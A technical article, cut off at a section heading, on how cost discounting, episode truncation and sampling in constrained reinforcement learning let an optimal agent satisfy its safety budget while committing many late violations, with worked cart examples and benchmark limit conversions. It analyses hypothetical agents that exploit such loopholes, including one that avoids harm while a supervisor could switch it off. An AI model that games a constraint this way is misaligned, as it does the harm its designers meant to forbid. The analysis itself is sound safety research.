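# How discounting, episode limits and sampling weaken cost constraints in safe reinforcement learning

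## How a cost constraint adds up harm over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step t, the agent observes a state (such as a robot's position and speed), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions or into probabilities over actions. The goal of training is to find the policy that earns the largest total reward. A trajectory is the record of one run, and a run is called an episode if the environment resets after each run.

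It is awkward to specify safety through reward alone, because enough reward can outweigh any harm. Safe reinforcement learning therefore often gives each step a separate cost c_t, a non-negative number for harm or rule-breaking, and requires the policy to keep the accumulated cost within a budget d. The cost can be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, or it can grow as the agent nears a boundary. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) allows both.

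Sometimes the right way to add up cost is obvious. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station, so the cost to add up is the total energy used. Nothing physical determines how to add up collisions, near misses and trespasses, so the designer has to choose a rule. Some rules count late harm for very little or leave some harm out altogether. Under such a rule, an agent that maximises reward can satisfy its constraint and still do damage that the designer meant to forbid.

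### The standard constraint

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP: a sequential decision problem in which a policy maximises expected reward subject to limits on expected accumulated cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a CMDP by taking an ordinary decision process and attaching a cost function, a discount factor for cost and a threshold. In symbols, the policy must

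maximise E_π[ Σ_t γ_r^t r_t ]  subject to  E_π[ Σ_t γ_c^t c_t ] ≤ d.

E_π is the average over all the trajectories that policy π could produce, given randomness in both the environment and the policy. Σ_t sums over steps from t = 0 to t = T − 1, where the horizon T is the number of steps that count and may be infinite. The reward discount factor γ_r and the cost discount factor γ_c are numbers between 0 and 1. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ_r^t, and the cost by γ_c^t. With γ_c = 0.9, costs at steps 0, 1 and 2 have weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Setting γ_c = 1 weights costs at all steps equally.

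The budget d can only be interpreted once the weights are known. If each step costs at most 1 and γ_c = 0.9, the infinite discounted sum is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a budget of 25 would have no effect. For this reason, *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) requires the budget to be on the same scale as the discounted sum.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Wachi and colleagues compare seven constraint formulations, including stricter ones that limit the cost of every step or must hold with probability 1. A running tally of the unspent budget connects cumulative constraints to per-step ones.

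### Three choices about time

Defining a cumulative constraint means choosing how much weight to give each step, which steps to count, and when to measure the cost. The literature has no single convention. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives cost its own discount factor, strictly below 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) uses an undiscounted sum over T steps, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control* discounts the reward but not the cost. *FISAR* (2020) notes that the reward and cost discount factors may differ but uses one for both "for notational simplicity".

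These choices can change the total cost of a trajectory. Suppose a delivery cart in a warehouse makes a trip of ten steps, numbered 0 to 9. It cuts across a pedestrian lane at steps 1 and 8, each time at a cost of 1, and the remaining steps have zero cost. The cart does exactly this on every trip, so the average cost per trip equals the sum over a single trip. The budget is d = 1.5.

| Rule for adding up | Step 1 | Step 8 | Total cost | Within budget? |
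|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps, equal weight | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| All ten steps, γ_c = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.91 | No |
| All ten steps, γ_c = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Steps 0 to 7 only, equal weight | 1 | not counted | 1 | Yes |
| A check at every second step from 0, equal weight | missed | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A check at every third step from 0, equal weight | missed | missed | 0 | Yes |

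The cart's behavior and the budget d are the same in all six rows. A designer who moved to γ_c = 0.9 could lower d to compensate, but no single d would make the constraint treat the two crossings equally. The sampling problem in the last two rows can also arise in simulators that compute a cost at every step, as most do, because each step is itself a sample. A digital controller chooses an action and holds it for a fraction of a second before choosing again, and the cart keeps moving in the meantime.

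The row that ends at step 7 could have stopped for two reasons. If the cart reached its dock and shut down, the process itself ended, which is called termination. There was no step 8 at which to cross anything, so a total of 1 is correct. If the simulator reset at a fixed time limit while the cart was still under way, only the recording ended, which is called truncation. The process could have continued, and a cart that follows the same policy on a real floor will go on to cross the lane.

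*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes how to model termination by adding a terminal state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is zero. Setting the cost to zero in that state is just as reasonable, provided the harm stops there. Truncation has no such state, so zero cost after the cut-off is only an accounting assumption. Termination and truncation are easy to confuse. For instance, Lim and Yoo define their constraint as an infinite discounted sum, then work with fixed-length episodes and stop the sum at the end of each one.

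### Why anyone discounts

Weighting the cost of every step equally is often the obvious choice for a short task of known length. The arguments for discounting come mostly from work on reward, and researchers have applied them to cost in constrained methods.

One reason to discount costs is that some tasks have no natural end. A cart that trespasses every hundred steps and a cart that trespasses every ten both accumulate an infinite total cost, so a plain sum cannot rank them. If each trespass has a cost of 1 and the first happens at step 0, a discount factor of γ_c = 0.99 gives totals of about 1.6 and 10.5. The average cost per step is an alternative to discounting that also stays finite, at 0.01 and 0.1 for the two carts. Dewanto and Gallagher argue for the average criterion in the case of reward.

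A second argument is about computation. Write V_c(s) for the expected future cost from state s. It obeys a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next state s′:

V_c(s) = E_π[ c(s, a) + γ_c V_c(s′) ].

An algorithm can start from any guess for V_c, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as its next guess, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ_c, so with γ_c = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls below 1 within 22 passes. An update that shrinks errors this way is called a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution and that the guesses converge to it from any starting point. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same guarantee for a discount that changes with state and action, as long as the discount never exceeds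 some fixed number below 1. At γ_c = 1, the guarantee no longer holds in an endless task. A task with a known last step doesn't need it, because the algorithm can calculate the values backwards from the end.

Discounting also reduces noise in cost estimates. A sum of hundreds of random future costs varies a lot from run to run, so a learner estimating it from a few runs will often be far off. Discounting shrinks that variance by giving distant costs small weights, but it biases the estimate if the undiscounted sum was the real target. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this intuitively by treating discounting as if the process jumped back to a fixed restart state with probability at least 1 − γ at every step, which shortens the stretch to average over. A formula from Dewanto and Gallagher shows how short that stretch becomes. At γ_c = 0.99 and a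 maximum cost of 1 per step, all discounted costs from step 459 onwards add up to less than one unit.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained control policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, aiming to keep the chance of any unsafe state during an episode below a chosen δ. An undiscounted cost constraint is enough to guarantee this, but a discount factor below 1 performed better in their experiments. Discounting also weakens the guarantee. For ten steps, δ = 5% and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound they derived on the chance of an unsafe state rises from 5% to about 8.4%. A tighter cost budget restores the 5% bound but makes the policy more cautious.

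The remaining argument, unlike the others, is a claim about the world. Suppose that at every step some outside event, such as a person switching the robot off, ends the process with probability 1 − γ. The process then reaches step t with probability γ^t, so the expected undiscounted sum of the costs that actually occur equals the discounted sum. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this interpretation to introduce a discount into its equations. The interpretation holds only if the process is equally likely to end at every step, whatever the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ can be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies a case where the chance of termination depends on the cost accumulated so far.

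Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that belongs to the environment from "artificial" discounting, which belongs to the solution method. Finite sums, convergence and low variance make a discounted problem easier to solve, but they don't make a crossing at step 8 less dangerous to pedestrians than one at step 1. Giving the later crossing less weight is justified if there is a real chance that the cart will never reach step 8. But γ_c = 0.9 implies an average life of ten steps, and anyone who uses that value for a cart that runs all day has chosen it for convenience.

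### Prices, critics and two ways to fail

Most algorithms for CMDPs turn the constraint into a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, λ ≥ 0. The agent maximises expected reward minus λ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget. The algorithm raises λ when expected cost is over the budget and lowers it towards zero when expected cost is under. With λ = 2, a lane crossing is worthwhile only if it adds more than 2 units of reward at that step. Liu and colleagues trace much of the instability of these methods to badly matched learning rates for the policy and λ.

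The weight λ on cost also helps to explain why cost so often has the same discount factor as reward. Wachi and colleagues show that when γ_r = γ_c, the two sums merge into one discounted sum of a single signal (here r − λc), which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. When the factors differ, the optimal policy may need to depend on the time step. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if any policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy follows one fixed rule from a certain step onwards, but before that step its rule may change over time and may involve random choices.

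To evaluate an action, an algorithm must also predict the harm that comes later. It can do this with a cost critic, a learned function that predicts the future cost of a policy from a given state. The method of Liu and colleagues trains one critic for reward and another for cost, then shifts probability towards actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, with λ setting the balance between the two. A cost critic trained on a discounted sum learns to predict that sum, not the total number of harmful events. For the cart at step 0 with γ_c = 0.9, the correct prediction is therefore 1.33, although the cart will cross the lane twice.

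A policy can do harm through a loophole in the specification or an error in learning, and the two look the same to an observer. Suppose the constraint uses γ_c = 0.9 and d = 1.5, and each crossing saves time and so earns reward. The policy that crosses twice satisfies this constraint, so the specification has a loophole. More data or a better critic will not rule the policy out, and it is optimal if no other permitted policy earns more. Now suppose the constraint weights all ten steps equally, and the critic predicts a cost of 1.4 when the true cost is 2. The policy then violates the constraint because of an error in learning, and a better estimate would help.

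Lim and Yoo report errors that look like the second kind. They compared two ways of estimating cost, both with a safety margin, in simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 and 8,000 environments running in parallel. With sampled costs, the final mean cost was about 21 for each of two robots. With a critic's estimates, it was about 26 for one robot and 27 for the other, slightly over the limit, though with a spread of around 3 between runs. Lim and Yoo note that their margin does not account for errors in the critic.

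Mestres and colleagues bound such failures for their own algorithm. If training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability the violation at any point stays below a quantity that depends on the bias of the estimates and on sampling noise. More runs reduce the noise but not the bias. Reducing either would not close a loophole in the constraint, because the bound applies only to the constraint as written.

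A loophole therefore depends on what an optimal policy would do, which we can work out with arithmetic. Finding out whether trained agents exploit it takes experiments. A learner that falls well short of the optimum may never discover that late crossings count for little under the constraint, and a learner with a poor critic may cross the lane at step 8 even when the constraint has no loophole.

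## Why late violations cost less

With a cost discount factor of γ_c = 0.99, a violation with a cost of 1 at step 0 counts as 0.37 at step 100, 0.0066 at step 500 and 0.00004 at step 1,000, even though the harm is the same. About 23,000 violations at step 1,000 would use as much of the budget as one violation at step 0.

In a task without end, these shrinking weights remove any limit on the number of violations. Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step, forever. It can refrain, with no reward and no cost, or violate, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The budget is d = 1.5. If the agent refrains before step t and violates at every step from t onwards, its discounted cost is

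Σ_{k ≥ t} 0.99^k = 100 × 0.99^t.

An agent that violates the constraint at every step from step 0 on incurs a total discounted cost of 100, far over the budget. The total falls below 1.5 if the violations start at step 418, and below 1 if they start at step 459. An agent that starts violating at step 459 and never stops would therefore stay within a budget of 1, which a single violation at step 0 would use up.

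A stricter budget postpones the switch to endless violation, but only d = 0 prevents it. An agent can violate at every step from step t onward and stay within budget once γ_c^t ≤ d(1 − γ_c). With γ_c = 0.99, each tenfold cut in d delays that point by about 229 steps, so a budget of 0.1 permits endless violation from step 688 and a budget of 0.01 from step 917. The same problem affects budgets that designers derive from a permitted rate of violations. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a rate of 0.1 dangerous actions per step into a discounted budget of 10 by assuming that these actions occur uniformly over time, but an agent could meet that budget by refraining for 230 steps and then violating at every step.

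When the episode length is known, there is a limit to how much discounting can weaken a constraint. Mestres and colleagues calculate this limit for a constraint meant to cap the chance of any unsafe state during an episode. They divide the permitted chance evenly among the steps and discount both this allowance and the unsafe steps. The last step has the smallest weight, so dividing the total discounted allowance by that weight gives an upper bound on the expected number of unsafe steps, and therefore on the chance of having any. For a permitted chance of 5% and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 8.6% over 100 steps and 32% over 300. Over 500 steps it exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

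A policy that stays safe for 499 steps and is certain to be unsafe at the 500th satisfies the discounted constraint, so the bound is not overly pessimistic. Mestres and colleagues derive a tighter budget that would rule this policy out, but for 500 steps it is about 30 times lower than the original, and it lowers the cap on the chance of a violation at step 0 from about 1% to 0.03%. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) has a similar lemma: for any level of risk, a discounted limit on cost is strict enough if the discount factor is sufficiently high and the horizon sufficiently short.

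### How an optimal agent spends the budget

Violating at step t earns γ_r^t of discounted reward and uses γ_c^t of the budget, so the reward per unit of budget is (γ_r/γ_c)^t. To maximise reward within the budget, the agent should violate at the steps where this ratio is highest, until the budget runs out. If the remaining budget is too small for a whole violation, the agent can violate with some probability, because the constraint only limits the average cost.

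The table shows the result for γ_c = 0.99, d = 1.5 and three reward discount factors.

| γ_r | Best schedule | Discounted reward | Expected violations in the first 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Refrain until step 417, violate there with probability 0.13, then violate forever | 658 | 582 |
| 0.99 | Any schedule that spends the whole budget | 1.5 | 1.5 to 582 |
| 0.95 | Violate at step 0, violate at step 1 with probability 0.51, then refrain forever | 1.48 | 1.5 |

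When γ_r is above γ_c, reward is discounted more slowly than cost, so the longer an agent delays a violation, the more reward it can earn within the same cost budget. An agent with γ_r = 0.999 would earn about 1.5 by violating at the start, compared with 658 by delaying.

When the two discount factors are equal, reward and cost shrink at the same rate. Every schedule that uses the full cost budget of 1.5 then earns a discounted reward of exactly 1.5, whether the agent violates once or twice at the beginning or at every step from 418 on. All of these schedules are optimal, so something as incidental as the starting point of training could determine which one the agent learns.

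When γ_r is below γ_c, the agent violates early and then stops. It stops because it has little to gain from distant rewards, not because of the constraint, which would still have allowed endless violation from step 418.

When the cost is discounted, the constraint therefore never controls the undiscounted number of violations. But the agent benefits from delaying violations only under further conditions, which in this example means γ_r > γ_c.

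Raising the penalty for a violation only delays the incentive to violate. With a Lagrange multiplier λ and γ_r = 0.999, the agent gains from violating at step t whenever 0.999^t is larger than λ × 0.99^t. The right-hand side shrinks faster, so this eventually happens for any finite λ. At λ = 1,000 the agent refrains until step 764, and at λ = 1,000,000 until step 1,527.

This is an instance of a general result from *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008), which studies problems whose value is a sum of parts with different discount factors. From some step onwards, an optimal policy takes only actions that are optimal for the part with the largest factor. This happens because the relative weight of the other parts shrinks geometrically, until even the smallest mistake on the part with the largest factor outweighs everything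 at stake in the rest. If that part is reward, and actions that differ in cost also differ in reward, the agent eventually ignores cost.

The earlier behavior also needs only limited randomisation. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that an optimal policy needs at most one extra action per constraint in order to randomise. The example has one constraint, and the agent tosses one biased coin, at step 417. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for computing an optimal policy that minimises one discounted cost while keeping another, with a different discount factor, within a limit.

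Many methods avoid the mismatch by using the same discount factor for both sums, as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) does. But there is no general reason for the factors to match. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz describe a project in which interest rates and falling production costs reduce the weight of later amounts at unrelated rates.

An algorithm's design can also introduce a mismatch. Sauté RL, for instance, keeps a discounted record of the cost so far and changes the reward based on it. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this amounts to using one discount factor for the record and another for the modified reward.

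### Policies that do not know the time

A policy can refrain until step 417 and then start violating only if its actions can depend on the step number. Many algorithms search only among stationary policies, whose rule for choosing actions depends only on the state. In the example above, the state never changes, so a stationary policy must violate with the same probability p at every step. Its discounted cost is 100p, so the budget of 1.5 limits p to 0.015, or about 15 violations per 1,000 steps. With γ_r = 0.999, the best stationary policy earns 15, compared with 658 for the policy that starts violating at step 417.

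A gap like this can be unavoidable. *Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* (1994) shows that when rewards have several discount factors, there may be no stationary policy, even a randomised one, that comes close to the optimum. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005) restricts the search further, to stationary policies that never randomise. In the example, such a policy violates either always or never, and only a policy that never violates fits the budget.

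So a policy without access to the time is partly protected from this loophole, but the protection is fragile because in most real tasks something in the state changes as time passes. A delivery cart can avoid violations while its battery is nearly full and commit them once the charge is low, without reading a clock. The arithmetic shows only that the constraint permits such a policy and that an optimal agent with γ_r > γ_c would choose it. Whether training would find it has to be tested by experiment.

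### Putting off a cost that has to be paid once

Delay can also lower the discounted cost when the agent has to incur that cost only once. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability and, among the policies that achieve this, seeks the lowest discounted cost. In the paper's two-state example, the agent can stay in the initial state at no cost or move to the target at a cost of 1. It has to make the move eventually, but only once.

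Suppose the agent moves with probability δ at each step, and let β be the discount factor for cost. With probability δ it pays 1 now. Otherwise it pays nothing and faces the same situation one step later, when its expected cost J has shrunk by the factor β. This gives J = δ + (1 − δ)βJ, and therefore

J = δ / (1 − β(1 − δ)).

For β = 0.99, an agent that waits 10 steps on average before the violation (δ = 0.1) has a discounted cost of 0.92. An average wait of 100 steps lowers it to 0.50, and 1,000 steps to 0.09. The undiscounted cost is 1 in all three cases.

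As δ approaches 0, so does J. But at δ = 0 the agent never moves, which breaks the requirement to reach the target. For every policy that reaches it, another waits longer and has a lower cost, so no optimal policy exists. Savas and colleagues prove that policies arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost always exist. They construct one by taking the policy that would have the lowest cost without the requirement and adding a small chance of every useful action. In this example, the resulting agent stays put almost all the time.

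Savas and colleagues note that the problem persists even when waiting has a cost of 0.1 per step, if the discount factor β is small enough. Waiting forever then has a total discounted cost of 0.1/(1 − β), which is less than the cost of 1 for moving at once whenever β is below 0.9. At β = 0.99, the total is 10, so the agent moves immediately. It would delay only if the waiting cost were below 0.01 per step.

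They also give a test for whether an optimal policy exists. The test removes every action that lowers the best achievable chance of reaching the target, then minimises discounted cost without the reachability requirement. Any of the resulting lowest-cost policies that still reaches the target with the highest possible probability is optimal for the original problem. If none does, the original problem has no optimal policy.

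Savas and colleagues construct an example of this incentive in one of their proofs. An agent travels between places on a map, and every move has zero cost except the last one, into the destination. They set the cost of that move so that its discounted value is within the limit only if the agent has first visited every other place exactly once. Any shorter route exceeds the limit because the agent arrives sooner and the cost is discounted less.

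Part of their approximation method happens to remove the gain from delaying a violation. It gives each state the discount weight of the earliest step at which the agent could have reached it, regardless of when the agent actually arrives, and then adds up the weighted costs without further discounting. Arriving at a state later therefore doesn't reduce the cost incurred there. However, states far from the start still have low weights, so the same harm counts for less in them.

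If an agent isn't required to reach the goal, discounting can make giving up the optimal choice. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, with the agent starting at one end and the goal at the other. The five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at the start costs 1 per step. Without discounting, the trip costs 15 and the cost of staying forever is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip costs 11.4 and staying forever costs 10, so the optimal agent never leaves.

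### What else favours delay

The success criterion in Savas and colleagues' example is not discounted. Reaching the target after a million steps counts as much as reaching it after one, so delay reduces the cost without reducing the value of success.

Long-run average reward has the same property, since no finite stretch at the beginning affects it. Suppose the agent that can violate at every step maximises its average reward minus λ times its discounted cost. If it violates at every step from t onwards, it gets 1 − 100λ × 0.99^t. This rises with t, but an agent that never violates gets 0, so again there is no best policy. Feinberg and Shwartz mention that an optimal policy may not exist for sums of average and discounted rewards.

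An agent can benefit from delaying a violation even when γ_r = γ_c, if it can postpone the harm without postponing the reward. Suppose the cart earns a reward of 1 per step for work on either side of the pedestrian lane and has to cross the lane once during its shift. Crossing at step 0 has a discounted cost of 1 and crossing at step 459 has a discounted cost of 0.01, but the reward is the same. In the earlier example with equal factors, the agent gained nothing by waiting because each violation produced its own reward, which was discounted along with its cost.

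If the harm gets worse while the agent waits, as with a spreading leak, delay can increase the discounted harm. At γ_c = 0.99, it does so once the damage grows by more than about 1% per step. Discounting success instead of harm also favours acting early. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that an agent receives once, when it first reaches a designated set of states without having left the safe region on the way. Discounting makes a later arrival worth less, but the discounted value is positive exactly when the undiscounted one is, so a late arrival never looks impossible.

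### When the discount is a chance of survival

The best defence of discounted cost is the survival reading, which treats γ_c as the probability that the process continues for another step. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2021) also adopts this reading. If that probability is in fact 99%, then 100 × 0.99^t is the expected number of violations for an agent that violates the constraint at every step from t onward. An agent that waits until step 418 has a 1.5% chance of getting that far, and if it does, it commits 100 violations on average. A budget of 1.5 then limits expected undiscounted harm, although that average covers mostly harmless runs and a few very harmful ones.

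The defence works only if the assumed chance of ending is about right. If the true chance is 0.1% per step instead of 1%, the same schedule leads to about 658 violations on average. Setting γ_c = 0.99 implies an average life of 100 steps, which is five seconds for a robot that makes 20 decisions per second.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* states that the discount can be treated as a survival probability only if the random horizon is independent of the trajectory. That condition fails if the cart's run ends only when a supervisor sees it in the pedestrian lane and switches it off. Staying out of the lane until step 418 then guarantees that the cart is still running at that step and able to do harm. The discount puts its chance of surviving that long at 1.5%, which is far too low.

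An ending justifies counting later harm for less only if it also stops the harm. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* warns that the endings in its model are not the same as physical failures. In one variant, virtual termination, the agent stops earning credit for reward but the process continues. This can be useful for training, but it gives no reason to count later harm for less.

Even a constraint on the probability of survival can give late failures little weight if it averages over a random horizon. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is certain to fail at step 418 has an averaged survival probability of 98.5%, because the random horizon usually falls before that step.

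A single process also has only one lifetime, but with γ_r = 0.999 and γ_c = 0.99, the survival defence would require the agent to have a 0.1% chance of dying at each step when it collects reward and a 1% chance when it does harm. Shwartz shows that combining costs with different discount factors in general describes a process whose controller has only partial information, rather than one with several time scales. The survival defence is therefore strongest when γ_r = γ_c, where deferral brings no advantage in the example with a violation available at every step. It is much weaker when γ_r > γ_c, where deferral brings the greatest advantage.

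The example from Savas and colleagues has a similar inconsistency. If the process survives each step with probability β, the probability that the agent makes its costly move before the process ends is δ/(1 − β(1 − δ)), which is only 9% at β = 0.99 and δ = 0.001. The cost is low because the process usually ends before the agent completes its task, yet the requirement to reach the target assumes that the process continues for as long as the agent needs. If the cost and the requirement assumed the same lifetime, an agent that delayed endlessly would fail the requirement.

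When the chance of ending varies, the discount can vary with it. Pitis (2019) notes that no one has shown a fixed discount factor to be suitable for general use. He derives a more general form from seven axioms of rational choice. In this form, the discount can depend on the state and action, and it can temporarily exceed 1 as long as discounting prevails in the long run.

Discounting can make a violation count for less because it is distant, even if it is inevitable. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent designed to avoid this. The agent estimates future reward and future violations separately. At each step it finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses among those by reward, so it cannot reduce the weight of an inevitable violation by delaying it.

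## Training on one budget and reporting another

An algorithm can learn from discounted cost while its designers judge the finished policy by undiscounted cost. They run the policy for complete episodes, add up the cost of every step at equal weight and compare the average total with a limit. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used undiscounted totals to evaluate algorithms that train their value functions on discounted targets. They used tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. In the navigation tasks, a robot incurs cost at each step where it commits a violation, such as touching a hazard. In the locomotion tasks, it incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it exceeds a speed threshold. All the tasks they evaluated last at most 1,000 steps and have a cost limit of 25.

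Other work follows the same pattern. OmniSafe's *Offline Algorithms*, a set of benchmark results for agents that learn from recorded data, also uses a limit of 25, as do Lim and Yoo. Liu and colleagues train their critics with a discount factor of 0.99 and plot undiscounted episode cost against the target limit. FSRL, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, applies a single discount factor to both cost and reward, 0.99 by default.

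A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows violations at 2.5% of steps on average. With γ_c = 0.99, a discounted sum gives almost no weight to the second half of the episode. A policy that violates with probability 0.25 at every step has a discounted cost of 25 but averages 250 violations per episode, ten times the reported limit.

### Converting the limit

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues convert the episode limit into a discounted one for their algorithm, constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO). They assume that the agent is equally likely to violate the constraint at every step. If the expected total is d over T steps, the expected cost per step is d/T, and the discounted sum is

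(d/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ_c^t = d(1 − γ_c^T) / ((1 − γ_c)T).

For d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ_c = 0.99, the weights add up to almost exactly 100, so the converted limit is 25 × 100/1,000 = 2.5.

This limit is correct for a policy whose expected cost is the same at every step, but much too strict for one that violates early. Two violations at the start have a discounted cost of 1.99, and a third raises it to 2.97, so a policy with three early violations and none afterwards exceeds the limit. The limit is also much too lenient for a policy that violates late. An agent that violates at every step from n to the end has a discounted cost of 100(0.99^n − 0.99^1000), which falls below 2.5 at n = 367. The agent can therefore commit 633 violations in a row, about 25 times the reported limit.

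Twenty-five violations can exceed the converted limit even when they are evenly spaced. With one violation every 40 steps, the discounted cost is 3.02 if the first occurs at step 0 and 2.47 if it occurs at step 20.

The conversion works better when the last step still has substantial weight. With γ_c = 0.999 and 1,000 steps, the converted limit is 15.8, which allows 15 violations if they all come at the start of the episode or 42 if they all come at the end. With γ_c = 0.99 and 300 steps, the limit is 7.9, which allows 8 at the start or 95 at the end. Liu and colleagues shortened the episodes in their experiments to save computation, so the discrepancy was smaller than in a 1,000-step task with the same discount factor. *CAL*, the code for a later off-policy method, reuses their environments.

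The conversion also depends on knowing the episode length. In the notes to their code, *cvpo safe rl*, Liu and colleagues advise keeping the length fixed, and they let episodes end only at the step limit. The converted limit for a 200-step episode is 10.8, but an agent that ran for 1,000 steps with a constant violation rate could meet that limit and still commit 108 violations.

The timing problem remains even when every trajectory must meet the limit, not just the average over trajectories. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, define such a constraint and allow any discount factor from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 2.5, a trajectory with 633 violations at the end would satisfy the constraint.

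### A conversion that holds for any timing

A result from Mestres and colleagues shows how much stricter a discounted limit must be to hold regardless of timing. Their constraint on the chance δ of any unsafe state, which the previous section described, counts steps from 0 to T, so each step has an allowance of δ/(T + 1). Write U_t = 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and U_t = 0 otherwise. The constraint is then

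E_π[ Σ_t γ_c^t U_t ] ≤ (δ/(T + 1)) Σ_t γ_c^t.

The right-hand side is the conversion formula of Liu and colleagues, with δ in place of d and one extra step.

Dividing the right-hand side by the weight of the last step, γ_c^T, gives the bound from the previous section:

P(any unsafe state) ≤ δκ,  where κ = (1 − γ_c^{T+1}) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ_c)γ_c^T).

Without discounting, κ = 1 and the constraint guarantees the intended limit. With discounting, the bound exceeds the limit by δ(κ − 1), which Mestres and colleagues show is at most δT(1 − γ_c)/(2γ_c^T). They describe this as an error of order δT(1 − γ_c), which is accurate when T is fixed and γ_c approaches 1. But it leaves out the γ_c^T in the denominator, which matters a great deal in long episodes. For T = 1,000 and γ_c = 0.99, δT(1 − γ_c) is 10δ, while δ(κ − 1) is about 2,300δ.

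Dividing each step's allowance by κ restores the guarantee. The corrected allowance is

δγ_c^T(1 − γ_c) / (1 − γ_c^{T+1}).

For the same numbers, it is about 2,300 times smaller than δ/(T + 1). With δ = 5%, the allowance per step falls from 0.005% to about 0.000002%.

The corrected allowances, discounted and added up over the episode, come to δγ_c^T. This is the discounted cost of using the entire allowance at the last step, where discounting reduces violations most. The same reasoning applies to a limit on the number of violations. In a benchmark episode with steps 0 to 999, a discounted limit of 25 × 0.99^999, or about 0.0011, keeps the expected total from exceeding 25, whenever the violations occur. But an agent could then commit a violation at step 0 with a probability of only 0.1%. At a constant rate, it could commit about one violation every 92 episodes, although the benchmark allows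 25 per episode.

### Measuring cost from later states

The figure of 633 applies if the constraint measures discounted cost from step 0, as in Liu and colleagues' problem statement. Their algorithm measures cost from many different states, which changes the result.

CVPO is off-policy, meaning that it reuses data from earlier versions of the policy, stored in a replay buffer. At each update, it draws a batch of states from this buffer and shifts probability between actions so that the average predicted cost over the batch stays within the converted limit. FSRL's source code contains the same conversion formula, with T set to the environment's maximum episode length, and uses the converted limit at this point in the update.

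Suppose the states in a batch are spread evenly over the episodes of the current policy, and the critic correctly predicts the discounted cost from each state to the end of the episode. A violation at step k then affects the predictions at steps 0 to k. Its discounted weight is 1 at step k, γ_c at the step before, and so on. Averaged over all T steps, its weight is

(1/T) Σ_{j=0}^{k} γ_c^j = (1 − γ_c^{k+1}) / ((1 − γ_c)T).

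For γ_c = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this weight is 0.001 at step 0, 0.064 at step 100 and almost 0.1 from about step 500. Early violations now count less than late ones because few states come before them.

The table shows how many violations each version of the constraint allows in a 1,000-step episode with γ_c = 0.99, if each violation has a cost of 1.

| What the constraint limits | All at the start | At a constant rate | All at the end |
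|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total, limit 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Discounted cost from step 0, limit 25 | 28 | 250 | 862 |
| Discounted cost from step 0, limit 2.5 | 2 | 25 | 633 |
| Discounted cost averaged over all visited states, limit 2.5 | 79 | 28 | 25 |

Averaging over visited states therefore removes the loophole for late violations but creates a smaller one for early violations. In one formula, Liu and colleagues apply the converted limit to each state separately, which would be stricter than either version, but their algorithm's update uses a batch average.

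The real weights will differ somewhat from this calculation. The replay buffer also contains states from older policies, so if the agent has only recently begun violating the constraint late in episodes, many of the sampled states will not reflect this change. The critic may also mispredict costs near the time limit.

### The factor that policy-gradient code leaves out

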